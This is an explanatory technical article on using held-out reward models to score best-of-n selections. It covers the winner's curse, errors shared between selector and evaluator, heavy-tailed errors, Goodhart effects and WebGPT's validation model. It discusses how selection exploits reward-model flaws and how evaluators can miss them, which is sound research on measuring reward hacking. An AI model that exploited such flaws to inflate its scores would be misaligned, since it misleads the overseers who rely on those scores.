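# Held-out reward models as evaluators of best-of-n outputs, and the errors they share with the selector

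## What a held-out reward model is and why best-of-n needs one

A held-out reward model is a second scorer that grades an answer after a first scorer has picked it. Both scorers are usually reward models, which are neural networks that take a prompt and an answer and return a single number meant to track how good the answer is. Developers use these numbers to train chatbots and to choose among several drafts of the same reply. A second scorer is used because the first one's score for its own pick tends to be too high. Whether the second score deserves more trust depends on how different the two models are, and they often have a lot in common.

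### From preference pairs to a score

Reward models learn from comparisons. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained grades, so they asked people to pick the best of several texts instead. The usual training example today is a preference pair, which is a prompt, two answers and a record of which answer an annotator chose. In *Lecture 2* of a course on training with human feedback, Lambert gives the example of a prompt asking why the sky is blue. One answer names Rayleigh scattering, the other says it's basically just physics, and the annotator chooses the first. Annotators can also rank more than two answers at a time, as in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed people four to nine answers per prompt,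 which yields 6 to 36 pairs.

The Bradley–Terry formula, from 1952, turns scores into predicted choices. If r(A) is the score of answer A, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible under this formula.

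Developers build a reward model from a base model, a language model already trained on a huge body of text. They replace the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number, then fine-tune the model on preference pairs. Ouyang and colleagues did this with a 6-billion-parameter model and comparisons on about 33,000 prompts, a tiny amount of data compared with what the base model was trained on. Most of the features a reward model can detect in a text therefore come from the base model, and the preference data mainly determine which of them raise the score.

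The scores have no natural zero. The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding five points to every answer's score changes no prediction. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out that the added constant can even vary from prompt to prompt, and *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) adds that it doesn't affect any choice among answers to the same prompt. Researchers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, while Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, shifted theirs so that the language model's answers before any optimization averaged zero.

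The unit is less arbitrary, since one point always stands for the same change in log odds, but it also varies between models. A model trained on consistent annotator choices produces larger score gaps than one trained on inconsistent choices, and training can leave a network more or less confident than its accuracy warrants. Gao and colleagues had to rescale their reward models for this kind of reason. So a 2.1 from one model can't be compared directly with a 1.4 from another. Once both models are on a common scale, one can compare the score differences they assign between answers to the same prompt.

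### Best-of-n and the winner's inflated score

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to one prompt, scores them all with a model called the selector, and returns the answer with the highest score. It doesn't change the language model that writes the answers, so Lambert, in *Rejection Sampling*, calls it a sampling technique and separates it from methods that go on to train on the winning answers. Best-of-n is easy to set up, and researchers use it often. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a test of 113 reward models as selectors among 16 answers, and Gao and colleagues used values of n up to 60,000.

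This example uses one prompt, four answers and invented numbers. Target quality is what the scores are supposed to measure, such as considered human preference, and a model's error is its score minus target quality.

| Answer | Target quality | Selector's score | Selector's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.8 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.8 | 1.3 | +0.5 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| D | 0.1 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
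| Average | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.0 |

This selector's scores are right on average and rank the answers tolerably well. It returns B, which it scores at 1.3, though B is worth only 0.8 and A was better. The gain over an average answer is 0.7 by the selector's scores, but the true gain is 0.2.

The top-scoring answer usually wins partly because it is good and partly because the selector overrates it, so its score tends to be too high. *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (van Hasselt, 2013) proves that when each candidate's estimate is right on average, the highest estimate is on average at least as large as the true value of the best candidate, and strictly larger unless a truly best candidate is certain to get the highest estimate. One name for this effect is the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who overestimated the item's value the most. Drawing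 more answers gives the selector more chances to overrate one, and the review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) warns that a larger n can make it easier to find answers that exploit a flawed reward model.

Rescoring the same answers with an ordinary reward model won't remove these errors, because the scores barely change. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski rescored answers with three reward models on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, the new scores correlated with the old at 0.9996 or higher. The randomness comes from which answers are sampled. Some happen to have features that the selector overrates, and it will overrate them just as much the second time.

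### One model picks, another scores

Statisticians knew about this problem long before reward models existed. If a researcher tries many settings of a learning algorithm and scores the best one on the same data used to choose it, the result tends to look too good. van Hasselt cites an artificial problem on which the algorithm's actual error rate was 50%, equal to chance, but the estimate for the winning setting was 41.7%. The standard remedy is to choose the setting on one part of the data and score it on another. Double Q-learning applies a version of this remedy in reinforcement learning. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) explains that the method keeps two separate estimates of each action's value, using one to choose the action and the other to evaluate it.

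The remedy for best-of-n is to have the selector pick the winner and an evaluator that took no part in the selection score it. OpenAI's WebGPT project already did this in 2021. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) explicitly borrows the train/test split, dividing its preference data into a training half and a test half and fitting separate models to each.

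In the example above, suppose an evaluator gives A to D scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is again 0.6, but B is now only 0.3 above it, compared with 0.7 under the selector. B's score is still slightly too high, because the evaluator makes mistakes too. But if its mistakes are unrelated to the selector's, it is as likely to underrate the next winner as to overrate it, and these mistakes cancel over many prompts.

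A held-out reward model is a weaker check than a test set in supervised learning, because it supplies another model's guesses rather than actual labels, and two models can make the same errors even when they share no training examples. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) analyzes this problem in a related practice, in which analysts fit one model to choose a policy and another to predict its benefits. Splitting the data between the two models removes the part of the winner's curse that comes from reusing random noise, but it does not remove systematic error. For example, if the data follow a curve and a straight line is fitted to each random half, both lines will miss the curve in the same places. The paper constructs cases in which the promised benefit is spurious and arbitrarily large, even though the data are split and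 the models are stable, well calibrated and accurate on held-out data.

Reward models seem, if anything, more exposed to this, because they often start from the same base model. Suppose a different evaluator, which took no part in the selection, gives the four answers 0.9, 1.2, 0.5 and −0.2, perhaps because both models learned from annotators who overrated confident answers like B. Its average is also 0.6, so the measured gain from choosing B is 1.2 − 0.6 = 0.6.

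### What can be held out

"Held out" covers at least six different arrangements. They remove different things, and each leaves something in common between selector and evaluator.

1. *A fresh score from the same judge.* Some judges are language models that a researcher prompts for a grade, and their grades vary from one call to the next. Shah and Li (2026), in *Holdout Best-of-N*, show that one new, independent score for the winner is enough for an unbiased estimate of what the judge would give it on average. If only a fixed table of existing scores is available, they choose the winner on all columns but one, score it on the remaining column and rotate. This takes out the randomness of individual calls and nothing else. Every lasting bias of the judge is still there.

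2. *The fine-tuning seed.* A developer trains the same base model on the same preference pairs again, changing only the random choices made along the way, such as the starting values of the new scoring layer. The two models still have the base model, the data and the annotators in common.

3. *The preference data.* This is the split that Bai and colleagues made. Neither model sees the other's pairs, so accidents of the particular sample drop out. Both halves come from the same pool of annotators working under the same instructions, though, and the base model may well be the same. Bai and colleagues say themselves that the two models may fail together.

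4. *The pretraining seed.* Here the base models differ, but only by chance. Eisenstein and colleagues trained five from scratch, each with its own random starting values and its own sample from one large collection of web text. Few groups can afford this. The collection, the network design and, in their experiment, the preference data stayed the same.

5. *The base model or family.* Selector and evaluator grow out of different language models, possibly from different companies. This replaces the network design and much of the training recipe, though both base models have probably read a lot of the same public web. If developers then fine-tune both on the same preference dataset, the annotators' tastes go into both. Eisenstein and colleagues worried about this with their own evaluator, a larger model trained on the same preferences as the selectors, and so they also used a prompted judge,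 Google's PaLM 2, that had not seen those data.

6. *The annotators.* New people label the evaluator's training data. Ouyang and colleagues tested how much the people matter by dividing their labelers into five groups, training on four and predicting the choices of the fifth. Accuracy was 69.6%, against 72.4% for labelers whose choices were in the training data.

The small drop in the labeler experiment is some evidence that reward models don't learn the whims of individuals, but it is weaker evidence about shared error. People who passed the same screening test and read the same instructions may agree because they recognise good answers or because they take the same shortcuts, and the reward model's accuracy would look the same in both cases. For example, the summarization models trained by Ziegler and colleagues ended up copying whole sentences from the source, possibly because some labelers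 checked for copying as a quick test of a summary's accuracy. The researchers called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who supplied its training labels, but new labelers with the same habit would not have been much safer.

The list is only roughly ordered from least to most strict. An evaluator built on another company's base model but fine-tuned on the selector's preference data keeps the annotators' biases and drops those of the selector's base model. An evaluator built on the selector's base model with new annotators does the reverse. Which is the better check depends on where the selector's errors come from, and that is usually unknown. Only cost prevents a developer from changing several things at once.

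### Three questions for a held-out score

People use held-out scores to answer three questions that are easy to run together.

A held-out score is well suited to checking whether the selector overfit its own quirks. Suppose the gain is 0.7 by the selector's score and 0.3 by the evaluator's, on a common scale. A likely explanation for the difference is the selector's private error, the part of its error that no other model shares. A small gap is harder to interpret, because it could mean that the selector has few quirks or that the evaluator has the same ones.

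Selecting answers with a reward model does not guarantee that their target quality improves. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) tested 14 reward models as selectors among 32 answers to questions with verifiable solutions. On 30 of 70 combinations of reward model and benchmark, the reward model did worse than the best rule that ignores content and always returns the answer in a fixed position, such as the seventh. The best rule was chosen in hindsight, which gave it an advantage, but a useful selector should still beat it comfortably. A rise in the evaluator's score is evidence of improvement only to the extent that shared error, the part of the error that selector and evaluator have in common, could not have produced the rise alone.

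*By how much did they improve?* This question needs the most accurate evaluator, because even a modest shared error directly changes the estimated improvement. Both evaluators in the worked example correctly score B above an average answer, but one puts the improvement at 0.3 and the other at 0.6, when it is really 0.2. A researcher can't tell from the scores alone which evaluator to trust.

Developers who report a held-out score for best-of-n usually want to know how much of the measured gain is true gain and how much is error that the evaluator shares with the selector. The measured gain is the rise in the evaluator's score from an average answer to the winner, and the true gain is the corresponding rise in target quality.

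## How shared errors pass from the selector to the evaluator

An evaluator that shares some of the selector's errors will also overrate the winners. A small statistical model shows by how much.

### The parts of a score

For the answers to a single prompt, write the two scores as

S = V + C + U (selector)

E = V + C + W (evaluator)

V is target quality, C is the shared error, and U and W are the private errors of the selector and the evaluator. Each is measured relative to the average answer to the prompt, so each averages zero. The model also assumes that the four parts are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve). Variance measures the spread of each part, and the standard deviation (sd) is its square root. Because the parts are independent, their variances add: Var(S) = Var(V) + Var(C) + Var(U).

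Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, split the scores of a panel of judges in much the same way, but add a term for an offset that a judge applies to every answer to a given prompt. Such offsets can badly distort a correlation computed across prompts. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 grade four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its grades correlated with reference labels at 0.47 over the whole dataset but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. About three quarters of the variance in the grades came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt. Every variance and correlation in the model is therefore defined over answers to the same prompt.

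### Three gains from one selection

The winner's selector score depends on how far the highest of n draws tends to lie above the average. Call this distance m, measured in standard deviations. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives an exact integral, which for the highest draw is

m = n ∫ x Φ(x)^(n−1) φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. In a University of Washington table of such values, m is 0.564 for two draws and 1.766 for sixteen. The gain by the selector's own scores is therefore

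reported gain = m · sd(S).

The true gain is smaller because only part of a high score comes from quality. For independent normal parts, each part accounts on average for a fraction of the score equal to its fraction of the variance. If quality makes up half of Var(S), an answer that scores 2 points above average is on average 1 point better than average. Gao and colleagues used this rule for a single reward model with independent noise. Multiplying the reported gain by Var(V)/Var(S) gives

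true gain = m · Var(V) / sd(S).

The evaluator's score for the winner contains V and C, both of which the selection has pushed up. It also contains W, which had no influence on the selection and so still averages zero among winners. Hence

measured gain = m · (Var(V) + Var(C)) / sd(S).

Statisticians worked out this kind of formula long before reward models existed. They call the second score of a top-ranked item its concomitant, and *On the relation between extremal dependence and concomitants* (2023) mentions selection procedures as one of the main uses of concomitants. *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) credits David and Galambos with the classical result that the expected concomitant of the maximum is m times the second score's standard deviation times the correlation between the two scores. Applied to S and E, this result gives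 the same measured gain.

The selector's inflation is its reported gain minus the true gain, or m · (Var(C) + Var(U)) / sd(S). The evaluator still overstates the gain by m · Var(C) / sd(S). Dividing one by the other gives

surviving share = Var(C) / (Var(C) + Var(U)).

Since Var(C) is the covariance of the two models' errors, the surviving share is that covariance divided by the variance of the selector's error. The share doesn't depend on m or sd(S), so it is the same whether the selector chooses between two answers or among thousands.

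Suppose Var(V) = 1 and Var(C), Var(U) and Var(W) are each 0.5. Then Var(S) = 2, and half of the selector's error variance is shared.

| n | m | Selector's reported gain | Evaluator's measured gain | True gain | Evaluator's overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.564 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 1.029 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 | 0.36 |
| 16 | 1.766 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 | 0.62 |
| 32 | 2.070 | 2.93 | 2.20 | 1.46 | 0.73 |

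With 16 answers, the selector's scores show a gain of 2.50, twice the true gain of 1.25. The evaluator's scores show a gain of 1.87, which removes half of the inflation. Drawing more answers doesn't change that fraction, but the evaluator's overstatement keeps growing because the total inflation grows.

The model also implies that the ratio of measured to reported gain is constant, here 0.75. We can test this on real scores without knowing the true gain. In the largest summarization models that Eisenstein and colleagues trained, the ratio was 0.76 at both n = 2 and n = 64 when the selector and evaluator had different pretraining seeds. This supports the straight-line relation between the two scores but doesn't test the surviving share, which depends on the unknown V.

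The evaluator's private error adds noise to the measured gain but doesn't bias it. In the example, the measured gain for a single prompt varies by roughly one point around its average, so a few hundred prompts bring the standard error down to about 0.05. Using more prompts will not reduce the overstatement of 0.62.

Improving the selector can make the held-out check look better than it is. Suppose a developer averages several selectors that differ only in fine-tuning seed, and this cuts Var(U) from 0.5 to 0.1. With 16 answers, the reported gain falls to 2.23, the measured gain rises to 2.09 and the true gain rises to 1.40. The reported and measured gains now differ by only 0.14, but the evaluator overstates the true gain by 0.70, up from 0.62. The surviving share has risen from 50% to 83% because most of the selector's remaining error is shared with the evaluator.

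Shared error needn't be equally strong in both models. More generally, as long as the errors are unrelated to quality,

surviving share = residual correlation × sd(evaluator's error) / sd(selector's error).

If an evaluator's errors are half the size of the selector's and their residual correlation is 0.5, the evaluator's score contains 25% of the selector's inflation. This share can exceed 100% if the evaluator has a stronger version of the selector's bias, making the held-out score more inflated than the score it was supposed to correct.

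### Two worlds with the same scores

A researcher sees S and E but not their parts, so they may be unable to tell two cases apart. In the example, quality had a variance of 1 and shared error had a variance of 0.5. In the other case, quality has a variance of 1.5 and there is no shared error.

| With n = 16 | Shared-error world | No-shared-error world |
|---|---|---|
| Var(V) | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Var(C) | 0.5 | 0 |
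| Var(U) and Var(W), each | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correlation between S and E | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Residual correlation | 0.5 | 0 |
| Selector's reported gain | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| Evaluator's measured gain | 1.87 | 1.87 |
| True gain | 1.25 | 1.87 |

The evaluator is exactly right in one world and 50% too high in the other, but a researcher could not tell from the scores which world this is. The correlation between S and E is 0.75 in both, and because all the parts are normal, every other statistic of S and E is the same too. If Var(V) were zero and Var(C) were 1.5, the scores would still look the same, but best-of-n would achieve nothing.

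High agreement between two reward models is therefore ambiguous. Their disagreement doesn't measure shared error either, because subtracting one score from the other cancels both V and C and leaves U − W. Afrin and Shihab prove a general version of this limit that holds for any number of judges and doesn't require normal distributions.

If a less similar evaluator gives a smaller gain, it may lack a bias that the old one shared with the selector, or it may just be noisier. Confusing the two is a particular risk when researchers put scores on a common scale by dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation, because the measured gain then equals m times the correlation between S and E. In the example without shared error, raising the evaluator's private variance from 0.5 to 2.5 lowers the standardized gain from 1.32 to 0.94, though the winners are exactly as good as before. Telling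 the two explanations apart requires information about V from another source, such as answers with known solutions or careful human labels.

### What unselected answers already reveal

Best-of-n selects an answer without changing it. Whether an answer wins depends only on its selector score S and its rivals' scores, and the rivals are independent draws. So once an answer's S is known, the fact that it won gives no further information about its quality or its evaluator score E. A winner with S = 2.5 has the same expected E as any other answer to that prompt with S = 2.5, including one that lost to an answer with S = 2.6.

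Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, write this as a formula for the winner's expected quality, and the same argument works for the evaluator's score. Let u be an answer's rank by selector score among all possible answers to the prompt, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. Let Q(u) be the average evaluator score at that rank. Then

expected evaluator score of the winner = ∫ Q(u) · n · u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

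The curve Q describes unselected answers. Only the weight n · u^(n−1) changes with n, shifting toward the top ranks as n grows. At n = 64, about half of all winners come from the top 1% of answers.

For a finite pool, the measured gain can be calculated by counting. If both models have scored a pool of K answers, the selector picks the answer it ranks j-th from the bottom in a random draw of n answers with probability (j−1 choose n−1) / (K choose n). In the previous section's four-answer example, the selector ranked the answers B, A, C, D from best to worst. Among random pairs, it picks B half the time, A a third of the time, C a sixth of the time and D never. The evaluator with unrelated errors scored them 0.9, 1.2, 0.2 and 0.1 respectively, so best-of-2 has an expected evaluator score of 0.88, a gain of 0.28 over the average of 0.6. The same scores can be used to calculate the measured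 gain for every n up to K, without further sampling.

In the normal example, the evaluator's score rises by 0.75 points for each point of selector score, among ordinary answers as much as among winners. A winner that scores 2.50 with the selector should therefore score about 1.87 with the evaluator. The two models disagreed by just as much about high-scoring answers before selection, so the 0.63-point gap isn't evidence that best-of-n has found an unusual kind of answer that fools the selector. Researchers in molecule design have built a test on this kind of adjusted expectation.

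The same reasoning applies to true quality. If humans label a sample of ordinary answers spread over the whole range of selector scores, those labels are enough in principle to estimate the winners' quality, though it is hard to find enough answers near the top of the range. The reasoning fails once a developer trains the language model on the selector's scores, because training changes which answers the model writes, and the same score may then belong to a different kind of answer.

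### Where the normal model fails

With independent normal parts, true gain is never negative and always grows with n. Gao and colleagues point out that independent noise of the kind they modeled would make true reward rise steadily with the reward model's score, but in their experiments true reward sometimes fell as the score rose. They conclude that either the noise had a different distribution or something other than noise was involved.

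Even where selection helps, the formulas can overestimate the gain. They imply that the fraction of the best possible gain that a selector achieves equals the correlation between its scores and quality. Landesberg's judge had a within-prompt correlation of 0.27 but achieved 21.0% of the best possible gain, rather than the predicted 27%. A plausible reason is that the judge used only about 20 distinct grades and gave both answers the same grade in two thirds of comparisons, whereas normally distributed scores never tie.

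#### Errors that depend on quality

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep the normal distributions but let the error correlate with quality. If quality has variance a, the error has variance b and their covariance is c, then among very high-scoring answers each extra point of score brings

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

points of quality on average. With c = 0 this is the earlier rule. If c is negative enough to outweigh a, higher scores go with worse answers. An evaluator with the same error would still report a gain.

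Some of the correlation between the models' errors and quality comes only from the units of the scores. Suppose both models raise their score by only 0.7 points when an answer is one point better. Their errors then correlate negatively with quality, and in the running example the surviving share falls from 50% to 37%. Dividing both scores by 0.7 would remove the correlation and bring the share back to 50%. The share therefore depends on how the scores are calibrated, and a researcher can't work out the 0.7 factor from the two scores without a reference for quality.

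The size of the selector's errors can also vary with answer quality. Gui and colleagues prove that even normally distributed errors can push best-of-n below random choice if they are largest for bad answers. The highest scores then come mostly from bad answers, because their scores vary the most. In one simulation where best-of-n failed this way, the selector still ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly. Whether an evaluator catches this failure depends on whether it makes the same errors on the same bad answers. For example, two reward models may both score garbled text erratically but give high scores to different garbled texts.

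#### Heavy tails

A distribution has heavy tails if very large values are much more common than in a bell curve. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that if errors are independent and sufficiently light-tailed, and quality has no upper bound, then quality rises without limit as the required score rises. Quality may not rise without limit if the errors are heavy-tailed.

Gui and colleagues analyze the case where quality has an upper bound. With normal errors, the winners' quality approaches that bound as n grows. With Laplace errors, which have somewhat heavier tails, it levels off below the bound. With still heavier tails, such as those of Student's t distribution, the winners' quality eventually falls back to that of a random answer, because an enormous score nearly always reflects an enormous error. In their simulations with up to 512 answers, the heaviest-tailed errors produced a clear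 downturn in quality at every level of correlation they tried.

If the selector's private error is heavy-tailed, the evaluator's score for the winner falls back along with quality, and the held-out check works well. If the shared error is heavy-tailed, the evaluator's score keeps rising while quality falls back, and the surviving share approaches 100% as n grows. The share is therefore independent of n only for normal errors and a few similar cases.

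Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a more extreme case, in which errors are heavy-tailed and the largest tend to fall on the worst answers. Tighter selection then drives quality down to its minimum.

#### Errors among the top-scored answers

Correlations usually fall among high scorers, even if nothing has gone wrong. Majka and El-Mhamdi prove that for normal distributions, as the cutoff rises, the correlation between score and quality among answers above it goes to zero, while their average quality continues to increase. They call this the benign form of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The correlation between S and E falls in the same way, so a weak correlation between two reward models among selected answers isn't, on its own, a sign that their errors are independent.

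More seriously, the errors themselves may be different among the best answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compares a reward model that reverses the order of the best answers with one that reverses the order of an equal fraction of the worst. Its theory weights errors exponentially by reward, so under strong optimization, mistakes among the best answers do far more damage than mistakes among the worst.

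Two reward models can have a modest residual correlation over ordinary answers and still share the errors that determine which answer is selected. Under the normal model with a residual correlation of 0.5, when the selector's error is in its top 1%, the evaluator's error is in its own top 1% only about one time in eight. But if both models reward the same trick, they may both overrate an answer every time the trick appears, and a rare enough trick barely affects the overall correlation.

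Gui and colleagues show that a defect confined to the top fraction δ of answers has little effect until n is around 1/δ. If the defect affects the top 0.1%, a sample of 16 answers has a 1.6% chance of including an affected answer, while a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance. A held-out check at n = 16 is therefore weak evidence about n = 1,000.

Gui and colleagues also looked for failures among the highest-scored answers in real data, using 13 reward models on five kinds of task with 32 answers per prompt. In 6 of the 65 combinations of model and task, all in code generation, the top-scored eighth of answers was worse than average. Selecting programs with one of the reward models, Starling-7B, lowered the share that were correct by 16.5 percentage points at n = 32 compared with taking a single answer. Outside code generation, the prediction that higher-scored answers are better on average mostly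 held at this scale. These results are somewhat reassuring about selectors, but they don't show whether an evaluator would have shared the errors in the code tasks.

### Fresh scores from the same noisy judge

The smallest possible change of evaluator is to call the same judge again. The model covers this case if C is the judge's lasting error and U and W are the random variation in two separate calls. The judge's average score for an answer over many calls is then V + C.

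Shah and Li rotate the held-out score on a fixed table. With K = 3 scores per answer, they pick a winner using scores 1 and 2 and record that winner's score 3. They then pick with scores 2 and 3 and record score 1, and pick with scores 3 and 1 and record score 2. The average of the three recorded scores is an unbiased estimate of the winner's mean opinion for a selector that uses two scores per answer. A selector that uses all three may choose differently, and Shah and Li give an example in which averaging more scores makes the selection slightly worse.

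A table of K independent scores per answer can give an unbiased estimate of the selector's performance for every possible pattern of judge noise only if the selector uses J scores per answer, with J < K. The proof is easiest to follow when each score is a pass or a fail. The expected value of anything computed from the table is then a polynomial in the answers' pass rates, with no pass rate raised to a power higher than K. The expected pass rate of the winner contains the power J + 1, where J comes from the selecting scores and the extra one from the winner's own pass rate. The two can match only if J + 1 is at most K. The theorem applies only to an existing table, so a researcher who can collect one fresh score for the winner can evaluate a selector that uses all K.

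Requiring an unbiased estimate also increases the worst-case error. When the noise is normal and the selector uses K − 1 scores, the worst-case squared error of the best unbiased estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, while biased estimates can achieve 1/K.

The guarantee requires independent scores, which calls made in the same session or batch may not be. Suppose any two scores of the same answer have errors around the judge's mean opinion that correlate at ρ. If the average of J selecting scores overstates that opinion by one point, the held-out score will overstate it on average by

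Jρ / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

points. With one selecting score this is simply ρ. It is the surviving share again, with the judge's mean opinion in place of target quality. Averaging more selecting scores raises it, because the averaging removes independent noise and leaves the correlated part. With seven selecting scores, a correlation of only 0.1 carries over 44% of the error. In Shah and Li's simulation of that case, with mean opinions between 0 and 1, the held-out score overstated the judge's mean opinion of the winners by 0.055. At a correlation of 0.4 the overstatement was 0.183.

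Some judges have hardly any random variation to remove. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero, a setting meant to make a language model's output repeatable. Between 0.13% and 9.7% of verdicts changed, mostly on close calls. The paper also cites a study that found no variation at that setting in judges running on local machines. Calling such a judge again adds no information, just as with an ordinary reward model.

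Even when the scores vary and are independent, the method recovers only V + C, which still includes the judge's lasting error. Lasting differences between judges can be larger than the variation within one judge. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public-sector uses of language models, ran a judge ten times on the same outputs and found standard deviations of 0.043 to 0.054, depending on the criterion. Across three judges, the standard deviations were 0.100 to 0.221. Part of that difference is harmless for best-of-n, since some judges score every answer higher. On one criterion, for example, two of the judges differed by 0.075 on average.

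## WebGPT's validation reward model, 2021

By 2021, OpenAI was using a held-out reward model to score the answers that best-of-n selected from WebGPT, a version of the language model GPT-3 that searches the web before it answers. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) specifies the method completely and compares its predictions with human choices.

### The task and the two reward models

WebGPT answers open-ended questions, nearly all from the Reddit forum Explain Like I'm Five. It receives web pages as plain text and issues commands, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. When it stops browsing, it writes a paragraph-length answer that cites the quoted passages. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate about 6,000 recordings of people doing this task. They then collected about 21,500 comparisons, in which contractors read two answers to the same question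 and chose the better one or called a tie.

The selectors were reward models trained on about 16,000 of these comparisons. The researchers kept the other 5,500 for evaluation. Their evaluator, the validation reward model, had 175 billion parameters (175B) and was trained on a separate split of the data, presumably those 5,500 comparisons. If so, it was probably a little less accurate than a selector of the same size. Doubling the number of comparisons raised accuracy by about 1.8 percentage points in this project, so training on a third as much data would lower accuracy by almost three points.

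Human raters were too slow and too noisy for much of what the researchers wanted to measure. A comparison took a contractor about ten minutes, and contractors agreed with each other only 73% of the time. Many effects were also small; doubling the number of demonstrations, for example, raised the validation score by about 0.13 points, which corresponds to people preferring the better model just over 53% of the time. Distinguishing that rate from an even split by two standard errors would take about 950 comparisons, or nearly 160 hours of work, for a single pair of models. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) had used human judgments to study best-of-n with up to 2,048 summaries per post, but a reward model can score new answers with almost no time or money.

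### One pool of answers for every n

The quantity Nakano and colleagues wanted was the average validation score of the answer that the selector picks. For a question q and random answers A₁, …, Aₙ, it is

Rₙ(q) = E[validation score of whichever of A₁, …, Aₙ has the highest selector score].

Averaged over questions, the rise from R₁ to Rₙ is the measured gain.

To estimate Rₙ, the researchers draw one pool of N answers per question and average the winner's validation score over every possible subset of n answers from that pool. Each subset is a random draw of n answers, so the average is unbiased. The simplest alternative, running best-of-n many times and averaging the winners' validation scores, uses up n new answers for each score.

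Nobody has to go through the subsets one by one. Sort the pool by selector score, from rank 1 (lowest) to rank N (highest). The answer at rank i wins a subset only if the other n − 1 members all come from the i − 1 answers below it. There are C(i−1, n−1) such subsets, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Dividing by the total number of subsets gives the weight

C(i−1, n−1) / C(N, n).

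This is the counting rule from the previous section. The weights add up to 1 because every subset has exactly one winner.

With N = 4 and n = 2, there are six pairs. The lowest-ranked answer wins none of them, the second-lowest wins one, the third-lowest wins two, and the highest wins three. The table adds invented validation scores and the weights for the other values of n.

| Rank by selector | Validation score | Weight, n = 1 | Weight, n = 2 | Weight, n = 3 | Weight, n = 4 |
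|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1/4 | 2/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1/4 | 3/6 | 3/4 | 1 |
| Estimated Rₙ | | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

For n = 2 the sum is 0.2 × 1/6 + 0.8 × 2/6 + 0.6 × 3/6 = 0.60. The estimate dips at n = 4 because the evaluator gives the answer that the selector ranked second a higher score than the one it ranked first. All four estimates can be computed from the same four answers, instead of the ten that separate runs would need. Needing fewer answers was valuable for WebGPT because every answer requires a browsing session.

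Reusing one pool of answers has limits. When n equals N, all the weight falls on one answer, so the estimate for that question is as noisy as a single run of best-of-n. Estimates for different n also rely on the same answers, so an unlucky pool shifts neighboring points together, and a smooth curve doesn't mean the estimates are precise. Shah and Li warn against treating the candidates in one pool as independent repetitions. Standard errors have to come from the variation between questions. They also show that tied answers must share their weights equally, because otherwise the order in which the answers are stored affects the result. This matters more for judges with a few coarse grades than for reward models, whose scores rarely tie.

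The same weights work with any score. Applying them to the selector's own scores gives the selector's reported gain. *Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) includes a proof that this version is also unbiased. Gao and colleagues used the estimator for both their selectors and their gold reward model, which they treated as the truth.

Unbiased here means unbiased for the evaluator's opinion of the winner, including whatever errors it shares with the selector. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment*, extend the method to correct those errors with real outcomes, such as human ratings. They need one outcome per prompt, for an ordinary, unselected answer. To the evaluator's estimate they add

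w × (real outcome − evaluator's score for that answer),

where w is how many times likelier best-of-n is to return that answer than a single draw is. For a given evaluator, the corrected estimate is right on average even if the evaluator is badly biased. The price is noise. At n = 64, w can be as high as 64 for a top-ranked answer and is practically zero for a middling one, so most of the labels contribute almost nothing.

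### The match with human preference up to n = 64

Contractors preferred the best-of-64 answers to unselected answers from the same 175B model 68% of the time. That corresponds to a true gain of about 0.75 points if target quality means these contractors' preferences. OpenAI's later blog post *Measuring Goodhart's law* also describes a significant boost from best-of-4.

Nakano and colleagues plotted human preference at n = 1, 4, 16 and 64 alongside the validation model's prediction, and concluded that the validation model predicted human preference well in this range. At n = 1 the language model is compared with itself, so preference is 50% by definition and only the other three points test the prediction. The plot shows that the held-out score was roughly right, but it omits the selector's own prediction. It therefore doesn't show how much of the selector's inflation the held-out score removed,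 or even whether the held-out score was more accurate than the selector's.

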